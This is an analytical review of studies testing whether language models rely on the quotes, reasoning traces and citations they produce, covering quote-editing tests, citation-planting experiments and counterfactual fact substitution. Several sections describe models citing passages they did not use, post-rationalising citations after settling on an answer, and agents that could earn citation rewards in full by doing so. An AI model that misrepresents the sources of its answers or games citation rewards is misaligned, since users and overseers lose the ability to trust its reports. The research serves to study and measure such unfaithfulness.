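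The quotes in this study were also sometimes poor evidence. In the paper's worked example, the quote given for the claim that Bon Jovi performed the Crush Tour is "The Crush Tour is a third concert", which doesn't name the band. The final answer is still correct.

Quoting first has a clearer record of improving citations than of improving accuracy. In *CoTAR* (Berchansky, Fleischer and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 followed a few worked examples to pick out relevant spans from each passage, then wrote an answer that included quoted spans. The share of quoted spans copied directly from the cited passage rose from 81% to 90%, but the average score for answer quality rose only from 75.1 to 75.9. That average combines similarity to human-written answers with factual consistency, which fell slightly.

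### How quoting changes abstention

Accuracy can also move because the model becomes more or less willing to commit itself. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, show this with FEVER, where a model labels a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Three small models picked their evidence from numbered candidate sentences. One prompt told them to identify the evidence before choosing a label:

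| Model | Accuracy, neutral prompt | Accuracy, evidence first | "Not enough information" cases found, neutral | The same, evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 44.0% | 53.0% | 38.0% | 95.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 61.0% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 92.0% | 90.2% | 92.2% | 97.0% |

SmolLM2's 9-point gain with evidence-first prompting came from answering "not enough information" far more often. The share of supported claims it identified fell from 94% to 64%, and it never identified a refuted claim with either prompt. Its choice of evidence remained nearly useless, and the share of cases where it got both the label and the evidence right fell from 3.6% to 2.2%. Qwen, the strongest of the three models, also became more cautious and missed more refuted claims. In a similar test on HotpotQA, asking for supporting facts first left SmolLM2's accuracy unchanged and slightly lowered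 that of the other two models. All the prompts used the same output format, so the instruction may not have changed which part the models wrote first.

Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko (2026), in *Where Did the Evidence Go?*, found a shift in the other direction. For each of 108 questions about long conversations between real people, GPT-OSS-120B received the same ten retrieved messages under both of two prompts. The original prompt called for a minimal answer. The revised one allowed one short reason, required citations for it, and banned unsupported elaboration. The model chose its own citations, and a program repaired invalid ones. The system returned the citations with the answer, so this tests citing, not specifically quoting first.

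The share of answers with a valid citation to at least one annotated message rose from 30.6% to 37.0%. But the share that a judging model accepted fell from 62.0% to 55.6%. The counts explain why:

| Judge's verdict | Original prompt | Cited reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 32 | 36 |
| Partly correct | 17 | 21 |
| Incorrect | 18 | 17 |
| Accepted abstention | 35 | 24 |
| Wrong abstention | 6 | 10 |

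"Accepted" combines correct answers with abstentions that the judge thought reasonable. Fully correct answers went up by four, and accepted abstentions went down by eleven. Whether this counts as a loss depends on how much a user values reasonable abstentions and whether the judge identified them correctly. No person checked those labels. Grounding also rose partly because the model abstained less, and an abstention can never count as grounded. Among the questions the model answered, the grounded share rose only from about 49% to 54%. Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko ran this comparison after their main experiment, on questions they had already used, so it is best read as a warning about combined scores.

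### Right answers with incomplete evidence

In the news-article test, most correct answers came without a complete set of the required lines. Sonnet 4.5, which gained the most from having to cite, answered 82% of the questions correctly but gave both a correct answer and all the required lines for only 8%. This measure is strict, since it requires every line the dataset marks as evidence, and a news story may state the same fact elsewhere. The 74-point gap is still hard to reconcile with the idea that Sonnet improved because it gathered its evidence first, since most of its correct answers should then have come with a complete set of lines.

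A variant of the vegan test helps explain why some evidence goes uncited. The researchers added a second sentence stating that brandade is made with salted cod, so the text contained both steps of the reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash cited each sentence more than 99% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 cited the sentence about the character 65% of the time and the one about the dish 21% of the time. Sonnet may have missed the second sentence, or it may have learned what brandade is in training and not needed the sentence.

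The researchers then made the second sentence contradict what models learned in training. One version says black coffee contains steamed whole milk, so a lactose-intolerant character can't drink it. Average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 69.2%, and the share of answers that were correct and cited both sentences fell from 49.9% to 44.0%. Sonnet 4.5 lost about 16 points of accuracy, and only Gemini 3 Flash lost none. On these averages, the gap between the two measures narrows slightly, from 26.3 points to 25.2, although the researchers describe it as widening.

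The drop suggests that memory had helped the model answer the ordinary version. But even a correct answer about black coffee doesn't prove that the model used the false sentence. The question is which character cannot drink black coffee, and a model that has found one character with a milk problem could guess the name from that alone.

All these experiments measure the same kind of difference:

accuracy gain = P(correct | prompt that asks for evidence) − P(correct | prompt that doesn't)

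Besides adding the evidence, the two prompts change the instructions, the output format, how much the model writes and how willing it is to abstain. Searching for quotes could also make a model read the source more closely, which would raise accuracy even if the model then answered from the source and ignored the quotes. The lack of a gain doesn't show that the model didn't use the quotes, either. On the easy test with invented companies, GPT-5 could have relied entirely on the lines it listed and still scored the same as before, because it was already close to 100%.

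The answer depends on the quotes if P(answer | quotes, question, source) changes when only the quotes change. Testing this requires editing the quotes after the model has written them, keeping the rest of the prompt the same, and letting the model finish its answer.

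## Does the answer change when the quoted evidence is changed?

The Chrysler Building is a poor example for testing edited quotes, because the model could answer from memory. Suppose instead that the source is the minutes of last week's meeting:

> The committee chose Hill & Sons to repair the roof. Work will start on 12 May. The treasurer will be away in April.

A user asks when work on the roof will start. The model copies "Work will start on 12 May" and answers "12 May". The date could have reached the answer by either of two routes:

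source → quote → answer

source → answer

The model may also have used both, because the minutes are still in the prompt.

*Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) uses the same picture for problems that a model solves by writing out its reasoning, with the reasoning as the mediator. Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, splits the effect of a change into a direct part and an indirect part. To measure the direct effect, one changes the input and keeps the mediator. To measure the indirect effect, one changes the mediator and keeps the input. If an edit moves the start of work to 19 May, then:

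direct effect = P("19 May" | edited minutes, original quote) − P("19 May" | original minutes, original quote)

indirect effect = P("19 May" | original minutes, edited quote) − P("19 May" | original minutes, original quote)

Many experiments change the source and have the model write its whole response again. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) edited scientific papers, and *DocTrace* (2026) masked cited passages. These experiments measure the source's direct effect on the answer together with its effect through the quoted evidence.

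### Four tests on one quote

In each of these tests, the experimenter fixes the quote and the model writes only the answer.

| Test | Date in the minutes | Quote in the prompt | Answer if the model relies on the quote | Answer if it reads the minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the quote, keep the source | 12 May | "Work will start on 19 May" | 19 May | 12 May |
| Edit the source, keep the quote | 19 May | "Work will start on 12 May" | 12 May | 19 May |
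| Delete the quote | 12 May | None | No date, or a guess | 12 May |
| Use an irrelevant quote | 12 May | "The treasurer will be away in April" | No date, or "April" | 12 May |

If the experimenter changes the date in the quote to 19 May and the model answers "19 May", the quote influenced the answer, because that date appears nowhere else. An answer of "12 May" is harder to interpret, because the model may never use its quotes, or it may normally use them but rely on the minutes when the two conflict.

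Editing the source and editing the quote both leave one date in the minutes and another in the quote, and the model has no basis for choosing between them. The two tests differ when the model has memorized the original fact. If someone changed "Chrysler Building" to "Woolworth Building" in either the source or the quote, memorization would favour whichever text still had "Chrysler". Running both tests shows how much of the result is due to memorization.

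Deleting the quote tests whether the model needs it to reach its answer. An unchanged answer is only weak evidence that the model ignored the quote the first time, because a model that relied on it could still find the same information in the source document after the deletion.

If deleting a quote lowers accuracy, replacing it with an irrelevant quote helps explain why. If accuracy recovers, the model benefited from having some text in that position rather than from the text's content. If the model replies that the minutes give no date, it is treating its quotes as the complete evidence.

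These tests need two precautions. First, the experimenter should also try a harmless edit, such as "Work will begin on 12 May", and count how many answers change, because answers sometimes change for no good reason. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) gives an example in which a trivial change to a question altered the model's answer, even though its earlier reasoning still applied. Second, if the model reasoned before it quoted, the experimenter has to remove that reasoning or edit it to match the changed quote, because it may already contain the date.

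A literature search found no study that edits verbatim quotes while keeping the source fixed. The closest evidence comes from experiments on other kinds of intermediate text, such as written reasoning, checklists and code traces.

### Earlier edits to written reasoning

Researchers have edited models' reasoning in this way since at least 2023. Lanham and colleagues inserted logical errors into reasoning that models had written and found that the models often ignored them, according to a summary by Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*

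Newer studies have found similar cases. In one example from *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, a model reasoned that a star had exhausted its hydrogen and become cooler, and chose answer A. When the researchers changed the reasoning so that the star had gained hydrogen and become hotter, the model still chose A.

How much a model relies on its written reasoning also varies from one question to the next. In *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026), some of a model's correct answers to arithmetic problems depended heavily on the reasoning and others hardly at all. For some of the heavily dependent answers, the model gave the correct answer a very low probability without the reasoning. Quotes may likewise matter most when the model can't reach the answer without them.

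The text a model writes before answering can affect its answer even if that text doesn't mention everything the model took from the input. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses direct and indirect effects to measure how much of a hint's influence passes through reasoning that never mentions the hint.

Wang and Wei tested which features of the reasoning matter by giving models exam questions with fixed reasoning texts, then scrambling the texts. In one set-up with 1,500 questions, accuracy was 49.9% without reasoning and 84.2% with intact reasoning. It was still 83.5% when the sentences were shuffled and 69.6% when all the words were in random order. Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave almost no benefit, so relevance to the topic alone doesn't explain the gain.

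Another test replaced words in the reasoning that came from the correct option with words from a wrong one. Accuracy fell, but the models chose that wrong option only 6% to 8% of the time. So a changed answer may not be the one the edit implies, and a test should record whether it is. These experiments had no source document, so a model that bypassed its written reasoning could draw only on the question and its own knowledge.

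### Editing checklists, queries and code traces

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, chose tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from the mediator, so every edit to the mediator implies exactly one new answer. They tested twelve open models on four benchmarks.

In the chemistry benchmark, the model marks each item on a checklist as true or false, and the grade is the number of true items. One student explained why removing each successive electron from silicon takes more energy. A model marked seven of the eight items true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers changed one of those seven to false, kept the student's text in the prompt, and placed the edited checklist at the start of the model's reply. The model then gave a 6, as it should if it relied on the checklist.

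Let *m* be the model's mediator and *y* its answer, let *m\** and *y\** be the edited mediator and the answer that follows it, and let C be the rule. The study has two main scores:

consistency before the edit = share of items where C(m) = y

consistency before and after = share of items where C(m) = y and C(m\*) = y\*

On the fact-checking benchmark, the paper gives averages of about 0.72 and 0.49. Those figures match its results with the largest model left out, and with all twelve models they are 0.70 and 0.46. The table below gives twelve-model averages for each benchmark:

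| Benchmark | Mediator | Before | After | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (grading chemistry answers) | True/false checklist | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| AVeriTeC (fact-checking) | Yes/no answers to sub-questions | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| TabFact (checking claims against a table) | A query over the table | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| CRUXEval (predicting what code returns) | A line-by-line trace | 46% | 30% | 23% |

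Somov and colleagues focus on the gap between the first and last columns, but that gap can't be negative, because the last column adds a condition to the first. A model that made random mistakes in adding up its checklist would show a gap even if it never used the student's text directly. On RiceChem the gap is 17 points, but consistency falls by only 5 points after the edit, and on TabFact consistency rises. The "before" and "after" columns therefore better indicate whether the edits made models abandon their mediators, and they show a clear drop only for fact-checking and code.

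The code results are the best evidence that models bypass the mediator. One function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, so an input of 3 returns 8. If an edit to the trace changes the intermediate value from 4 to 7, the trace implies 14, but a model that reads the code instead will still answer 8. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave answers that matched its own trace on 74% of the code items before the edit, but followed the edited trace on only 17%. It was the most accurate at predicting what the code returned, so it had the least need for the trace. Llama-3.1 70B, another of the stronger models, followed 47% of the edited traces, so ability alone doesn't explain how often a model follows the edit.

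#### Corrections and counterfactual edits

Some edits were counterfactual, introducing an error into a correct mediator, and others were corrections, replacing a wrong mediator with the right one. In one successful correction, a model had marked four checklist items true but given a grade of 6. When given the right checklist, which had two true items, the model changed its grade to 2.

Models usually followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections. The difference was clearest for chemistry grading and table-checking, and smallest for fact-checking. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers could correct only the mediators that the model had first got wrong, and those items are probably harder.

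#### Stronger prompts, a tool and further training

The standard prompt doesn't mention that someone may have edited the mediator. The strongest prompt does, and it tells the model to treat the mediator as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", even against common sense. Here are some of the results on the fact-checking benchmark:

| Model | Consistent before and after, standard prompt | The same, strongest prompt | Accuracy, standard prompt | Accuracy, strongest prompt |
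|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | 31% | 21% | 63% | 39% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 46% | 65% | 65% | 61% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 50% | 76% | 72% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 59% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 10% | 1% | 40% | 0% |

Stronger prompts improved three of the five models in this table by 16 to 26 points, but made little difference on TabFact. Somov and colleagues conclude that the improvements are limited, which is true on average. Qwen3-235B's 0% accuracy is probably due to a formatting problem, since the only verdicts allowed were "supported" and "refuted" and even guessing should have got some right.

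Accuracy fell for all five models, which makes sense if they were following their own faulty checklists more closely. Even with the standard prompt, the checklist seems to have hurt performance on this benchmark. The eleven models tested both ways averaged 82% without a checklist and 61% with one.

The researchers also had eight models pass the mediator to a tool that applied the rule. In most cases this cut the gap to below 3 points, although Gemma-2 2B still had a gap of 26 points on the chemistry benchmark. (The size of the improvement is uncertain, because some of the gaps given for the no-tool condition don't match the main results. For Qwen-3 8B on fact-checking, one is 63 points and the other 41.)

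The paper attributes much of the original gap to the difficulty of applying the rule, but the tool removes two possible causes at once. The model no longer has to do the calculation, and it can no longer answer from the source, because the tool's output counts as its answer. With the tool, models' average accuracy also fell from 59% to 50% on fact-checking and from 49% to 28% on table-checking.

Preference training had mixed effects. The researchers trained two models to prefer responses that followed an edited mediator over responses that kept the original answer. Qwen-3 8B's consistency before and after an edit rose from 52% to 73% on chemistry grading and from 30% to 37% on code. On fact-checking, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, but this consistency fell from 31% to 29%. Llama-3.1 8B gained 12 points on code and 1 to 3 points on the other tasks.

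None of the mediators in this study were verbatim quotes, and a program can rarely determine an answer from a quote by applying a rule. The researchers also turned off the reasoning mode of the Qwen models, the only models in the study described as having one. All twelve models are now well behind the best current models.

### When the reasoning and the source disagree

Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, independently vary the source and the mediator, which here is the reasoning a model wrote before its answer (its trace). They use questions from HotpotQA and a similar dataset, MuSiQue.

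For each question, the researchers made a second version of the source that supported a different answer. In one, they changed the birthplace of the comedian Jimmy Fallon. The model wrote a trace from each version. The researchers then swapped the traces, so the model had to answer using a source that supported one birthplace and a trace that concluded another.

They did this in two ways. In "continuation", the source comes first, the trace sits in the model's own thinking, and the model answers immediately after it. In a "separate answer call", a new request gives the model the question, the trace and then the source. Neither method allows further reasoning. These are the results on HotpotQA, leaving out the few answers that matched neither text or both:

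| Model | Method | Original source, trace from edited source: follows trace | Follows source | Edited source, trace from original source: follows trace | Follows source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Continuation | 61.7% | 31.7% | 77.1% | 16.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Separate call | 9.4% | 84.4% | 22.5% | 71.7% |
| Gemma4-E4B | Continuation | 70.6% | 19.8% | 84.5% | 7.4% |
| Gemma4-E4B | Separate call | 11.8% | 81.9% | 27.9% | 66.4% |
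| Qwen3-14B | Continuation | 69.0% | 18.5% | 75.4% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Separate call | 21.2% | 72.7% | 46.9% | 47.5% |

With continuation, all three models mostly repeat the trace. With a separate call, they mostly follow the source, except that Qwen3-14B splits almost evenly between the two when the source is the edited text. The models always follow the trace more often when it gives the original answer, which suggests that they rely partly on memory. The edited sources may also retain clues to the original answer.

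The study also shows that deleting the trace can miss a difference in how models use it under the two methods. When the trace and the source agreed, removing the trace lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points on HotpotQA and by 10 to 19 points on MuSiQue, and the losses under the two methods were never more than 5 points apart. But when the trace and the source disagreed, the share of answers that followed the source differed by 30 to 61 points between the methods.

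Input order explains much of the difference. When the researchers kept the separate call but put the trace after the source, the share of answers that followed the source fell by 36 percentage points for Gemma and 31 for Qwen on HotpotQA, but by only 7 for gpt-oss. Telling Qwen3-14B to check the trace against the source and follow the source if they disagreed made no real difference, as it followed the trace 74% of the time with the instruction and 72% without it. Having it reason from scratch, with the old trace as notes that might be wrong, raised the share of its answers that followed the source from 14% to 87%.

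#### From traces to quotes

Quoting and then answering in a single reply resembles continuation, because the source comes first and the model's own quotes come just before its answer. If quotes work like reasoning traces, the model would often follow a wrong quote, and a two-call system that puts the source after the quotes would be more likely to correct the error.

A reasoning trace usually states a conclusion, which a quote may not do. For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, keeping only the last line of the trace gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping all of it. When the researchers replaced the right answer in a trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph, four sizes of Qwen3 repeated the planted title in 28% to 42% of cases, even though the full source was still in the prompt. A quote such as "Work will start on 12 May" is practically an answer, so it may influence the model in a similar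 way. If the quote says that a character is vegan and the question is about brandade, the model still has to infer the answer.

This may also be why the code models so often ignored edited traces while the models here repeated them. The reasoning traces here already contain a finished answer, whereas a code trace leaves the last step to the model, which can just as easily work from the code again.

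One of the study's control conditions comes close to testing real quotes. The researchers replaced the trace with supporting sentences from the source, chosen using the dataset's annotations and cut to about the length of the trace. Accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of the result with the trace on HotpotQA and was 2.2 to 2.7 points higher on MuSiQue. So extracted sentences can be as useful as the model's own reasoning. But people had picked the right sentences, and the researchers never edited them to see whether the answer would change to match.

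### Is a model right to ignore an edited quote?

A careful person who saw "19 May" in a quote and "12 May" in the minutes would trust the minutes. A model that does the same is behaving sensibly but fails the quote-editing test, so on this view the test penalises models for noticing a mistake.

If models ignore edits because the edits contradict the source, they should follow corrections more often than counterfactual edits, since corrections agree with the source. Somov and colleagues mostly found the opposite. This is evidence against this explanation, but it isn't decisive because the corrected items were probably harder.

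The trace experiments test this more directly. When the source was the original text and the trace was wrong, the six models tested with continuation still repeated the trace in 60% to 85% of cases across the two datasets, so they weren't reliably following the source. With a separate call, however, the three models tested followed the original source in 47% to 84% of cases, and many of those answers probably came from sensibly relying on the better text.

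Results with the stronger prompts also partly support the objection. These prompts state that the mediator takes priority over the source, which removes a model's reason to ignore edits out of caution. Three models gained 16 to 26 points on fact-checking, which suggests that caution explained some of their earlier refusals. Caution is a less likely explanation for the models that didn't improve.

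The objection is strongest as advice about design. In a working system, an altered quote most likely comes from the model's own copying error. Suppose the model miscopies a date as "19 May". If its answer follows the quote, the answer is faithful to the quote but wrong. If it ignores the quote and gives the correct date, the user gets a right answer with a quote that contradicts it. Checking each quote against the source by string matching before the model answers would catch the error, so the model would not have to choose between the two.

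Researchers can also avoid the conflict by removing the date from the minutes and leaving it only in the quote. If the quote gives 19 May and the model answers "19 May", the model can use the quote when the minutes don't contradict it. But this creates an evidence bottleneck for that one fact, so the result wouldn't show whether the model uses the quote or the minutes when both contain the date.

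## Do models cite the passages they actually used?

Three studies have tested whether cite-after systems cite the passages that shaped their claims. In two, researchers copied words from a model's answer into a different passage and checked whether the citation moved there. In the third, they changed a fact in the passages and checked whether the answer changed too.

### Planting an answer's words in another passage

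In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, the first version of the paper that defined a faithful citation, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to give cited answers. The questions came from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. For each question, the model received five passages of about 100 tokens each, predicted which were relevant and which it would cite, wrote an answer without citations, and then wrote one with citations.

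The researchers took a cited phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another passage. An unrelated passage ending in "Emperor penguin" doesn't establish which penguin is tallest, so it gives no support for the answer. They then asked the question again with the altered passage in the prompt and counted how often the model cited that passage for the phrase.

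The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when it came from a random document, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it. The paper's headline figure of "up to 57%" of citations comes from this last group.

It is easy to read too much into the headline rate, which is the highest of three and comes from passages chosen because the model had already treated them as relevant. The rates also exclude the 30% to 37% of cases in which the phrase didn't reappear in the new answer. If the random-document rate included those cases, it would be 9% (116 of 1,344). Command R+ can also attach several citations to one phrase. In one of the paper's examples, it cites three passages for the title of a novel, which the user had already given in the question. So the model may often have added the altered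 passage to citations that still included the right one.

The experiment also had no comparison run without the planted words. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes inserting irrelevant text doesn't change which passages the model uses to write its answer, and they couldn't check this from the outputs.

### Adding a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added the missing comparison. They told the model to answer only from five numbered passages, to end every sentence with exactly one citation, and to reply "I don't know" if the passages didn't contain the answer. Because each sentence has only one citation, a citation to the altered passage has to replace the original citation.

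In their main example, the researchers asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, an excerpt from Ledger's Wikipedia article that states this. Passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman television episode called "Christmas with the Joker", mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The researchers then added four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4 and ran the same prompt again. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the prompt.

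A program chose the words by taking whichever four consecutive words of the sentence had the most characters. After the second run, it found the sentence that best matched the original claim and checked whether that sentence cited the altered passage. The effect of planting is then a difference:

effect = P(cites the altered passage for this claim | words planted) − P(cites it for this claim | words not planted)

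The model gave 371 usable cited sentences on NQ. Of these, 52 cited the altered passage when the words were planted and none did without them, an effect of 14.0 percentage points.

The zero follows without a new experiment. Removing the four words restores the original prompt, and the model always chose its most probable next token, so it would write its original answer again. That answer didn't cite passage 4, which is why the researchers had picked that passage.

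| Dataset | Altered a retrieved, uncited passage | Altered a passage from another question |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% (52 of 371) | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI (questions with many answers) | 9.1% (29 of 319) | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% (64 of 433) | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9% (25 of 864) | 2.1% |

In the right-hand column, the researchers swapped in a passage from another question as well as planting words, so as a control they measured how often models cited such passages without the planted words. Across all the models in the study, this happened in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

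These rates are far below 57%. The models, search methods and number of citations allowed all differ. Counting only answers that repeat the planted phrase explains some of the gap, but not most of it. The lowest share of answers that repeated the phrase in the earlier study was 63%. If the same share of NQ answers had repeated it, counting only those answers would have raised 14% to at most 22%.

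#### Rates of 79% to 90% that meant nothing

The control matters most when the answer already cites the altered passage for a different sentence. Suppose an answer's first sentence cites passage 1 and its second cites passage 2. The researchers plant words from the first sentence in passage 2, rerun the model, and check whether the new answer cites passage 2 anywhere. It did in 58 of 69 cases on NQ (84%), and in 79% to 90% of cases across the four datasets.

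Somebody could easily publish that as evidence of rampant post-rationalisation. But passage 2 already had a citation from the second sentence, so the rate without planting is 69 of 69. The effect of planting is therefore negative, at about −16 points on NQ and −10 to −21 across the datasets. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the planted claim, the effect was 13 points on NQ and between 11 and 20 overall. (The earlier 55% figure for Command R+ doesn't have this flaw, because it counted citations for the planted phrase.)

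The negative numbers mean that in 10% to 21% of cases, a passage lost its citation after words from the answer were added to it. Adding those words should make a citation more likely, if it has any effect, so small edits to a prompt can evidently rearrange citations for reasons unrelated to what the edit contains. The main control can't measure this because it removes the edit. A stricter control would append four words unrelated to the claim and count how many citations move to that passage.

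### Search agents trained on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan then asked whether reinforcement learning on answer correctness also improves citations. In this training, a model attempts many questions, a program scores each final answer against a reference, and the model learns to produce more of what scored well. They tested Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents that other groups had trained this way from the same Qwen model. Because the starting model was the same, any difference comes from the later training.

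These are the shares of claims that followed the planted words into a retrieved, uncited passage:

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent did clearly better than the base model. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's rate on RAGTruth, which was 3 points worse. One would expect this from the rewards. R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its search, but none of the three agents was rewarded for citing the right passage or penalized for citing a wrong one.

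The study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points, though, which is about half the starting rate of 14%. For Search-R1 on NQ, the confidence interval runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse, so the data are compatible with training having nearly halved the rate. The agents had also learned to run their own searches over several turns, but here they received five fixed passages and had to reply once. Search-R1 answered "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, so the two models' claims came from different sets of questions. The result therefore doesn't settle how these agents cite when they search for themselves.

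Some search agents earn rewards for citations. In *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), the agent has to support the entities it identifies with correct citations that connect to the final answer. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a language model scores whether the cited documents contain every step needed for the answer and deducts points for irrelevant ones. Both rewards measure whether the citations support the answer, so an agent could earn them in full by post-rationalising, or settling on an answer first and then finding citations for it.

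### Does a moved citation show that the first one was unfaithful?

In the Joker example, the model may have first cited passage 1 because it took Ledger's name from there, or it may have known the name from training and chosen the passage by matching words. Four planted words then led the model to cite passage 4 instead. That citation is bad, but it could have followed in either case, so it doesn't show how the model arrived at the first.

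The move does show that the choice of citation depends partly on word overlap. Consistent with this, *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) found that the decision to cite inside a small Llama model depends heavily on matching names. This dependence on overlap is a practical problem even if most citations are faithful, because a citing step that relies on shared words will pick the wrong passage whenever that passage shares more of them.

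The planted words also change what the passage says. The sentence before them in passage 4 ends with "the Joker", and the episode's title also contains the name, so a reader of "Heath Ledger plays the" could reasonably guess the missing word. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a version of this objection. The prompt tells the model to answer from the passages, and passage 4 now contains the claim's words, so citing it could count as following instructions. They haven't checked by hand how many of the moved citations fit that description.

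Another difficulty is that an uncited passage may already have supported the claim, since only one citation was allowed per sentence. This is more likely on NQ, where all five passages came from the same document for 37% of questions. Moving a citation from one supporting passage to another is harmless. Passages from other questions mostly avoid this problem, but planting still moved citations to them in 2% to 11% of cases, so the problem can't account for the whole effect.

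The test can also miss post-rationalisation. A model could remember Ledger's name, then read the passages carefully and cite the one that states it, ignoring the planted words every time. The 14% therefore measures how easily a crude match can attract a citation, and is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of citations that are unfaithful.

### Changing a fact in the passages

Abbas and colleagues tested the answer instead of the citation, using a method they call counterfactual value substitution. A program finds a number, usually a year, that appears in both the model's answer and the passages, and replaces it everywhere in the passages with a false one. The model then answers the question again. The claim counts as coming from the passages if the model gives the false number, and from memory if it repeats the original. The researchers dropped undecided cases, such as answers with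 neither number.

For one question, the edited passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but the model still answered 1977 and cited three of those passages. The same model followed its edited passages on another question and answered that Apple made the first iPhone in 1967.

The researchers ran this on 800 ambiguous factual questions with six small open models:

| Model | Claims from memory | Share | Answers that objected to the source |
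|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 140 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 5 |

The four larger models gave citations for 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about the same as for claims from the passages. A reader could not have told the two kinds of claim apart by looking for missing citations.

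The first version of the experiment gave much higher rates because the program edited the text of each passage but not its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could still give the model the original year, even though every 2016 in the text had been changed to 2029. The test then counted the model's answer as coming from memory when it had come from the title. Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5 7B from 18.7% to 8.2%, and for Llama from 22.3% to 15.7%.

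#### Larger models and larger changes

Larger Qwen models generally draw a larger share of their claims from memory, although the 3B and 7B models have about the same share and most of the trend comes from the smallest and largest models. Llama has about as many parameters as the 7B Qwen model but nearly twice its share of claims from memory, so size is only part of the explanation.

A larger study that did not involve citations found a similar pattern. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London" followed by a question about the capital of Poland. Larger models tended to answer from memory more often, with wide differences between model families. Some of the smallest models almost never did so on certain topics because they didn't know the facts. The 0.5B model in the table may have such a low rate for the same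 reason, and not because it relies more on its sources.

Fouilhé and colleagues also found that rewording the question could change the share of remembered answers by up to 95 percentage points in a single model. Abbas and colleagues saw a smaller change when they varied the number of worked examples in the prompt. The share of Qwen2.5 7B's claims that came from memory was 5.4% with no examples and 12.6% with four. A rate measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for the same model with a different prompt.

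The rate also depends on how far the edit moves the date:

| Size of the change | Qwen2.5 7B, from memory | Qwen2.5 14B, from memory | Objections by Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% | 43 |
| 18 to 40 years (standard) | 8.2% | 13.3% | 140 |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% | 193 |

It is reasonable for a model to refuse to date a modern film to the nineteenth century. The researchers accept this and say the test measures resistance to contradicting evidence more than provenance in general. The smallest changes to the year come closest to measuring provenance, since a slightly wrong year gives the model less reason to reject the source. With those changes, the rates are 4.6% and 8.5%, and the researchers tried them on only these two models.

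#### Answers that object to the source

Qwen2.5 14B often questioned the passages in its answer, a response that neither of the two labels covers. When edited passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, it answered "December 20, 2029", cited two passages, and warned that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. The researchers counted about a quarter of this model's answers as objections, meaning that they gave both numbers and questioned the source.

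Such an answer uses both the passage and the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues count it as coming from the passages because it asserts the false number. Leaving these answers out would raise the 14B model's share of claims from memory from 13.3% to 20.0%, and counting them as coming from memory would raise it to 47%. Neither alternative is obviously better, so the 13.3% figure is less precise than it looks.

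A comparison with human judgments showed the same problem. Three annotators judged the same 120 answers from the 14B model without seeing the program's labels, and their majority verdict agreed with the program 83% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the program attributed the answer to the passages, while the annotators attributed it to the model's memory. Most of those 18 answers followed the passage but also objected to it.

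The substitution test needs only a model's replies, so researchers could run it on much stronger models than these. If the objections keep increasing as models become more capable, a two-way label will work even less well for those models.

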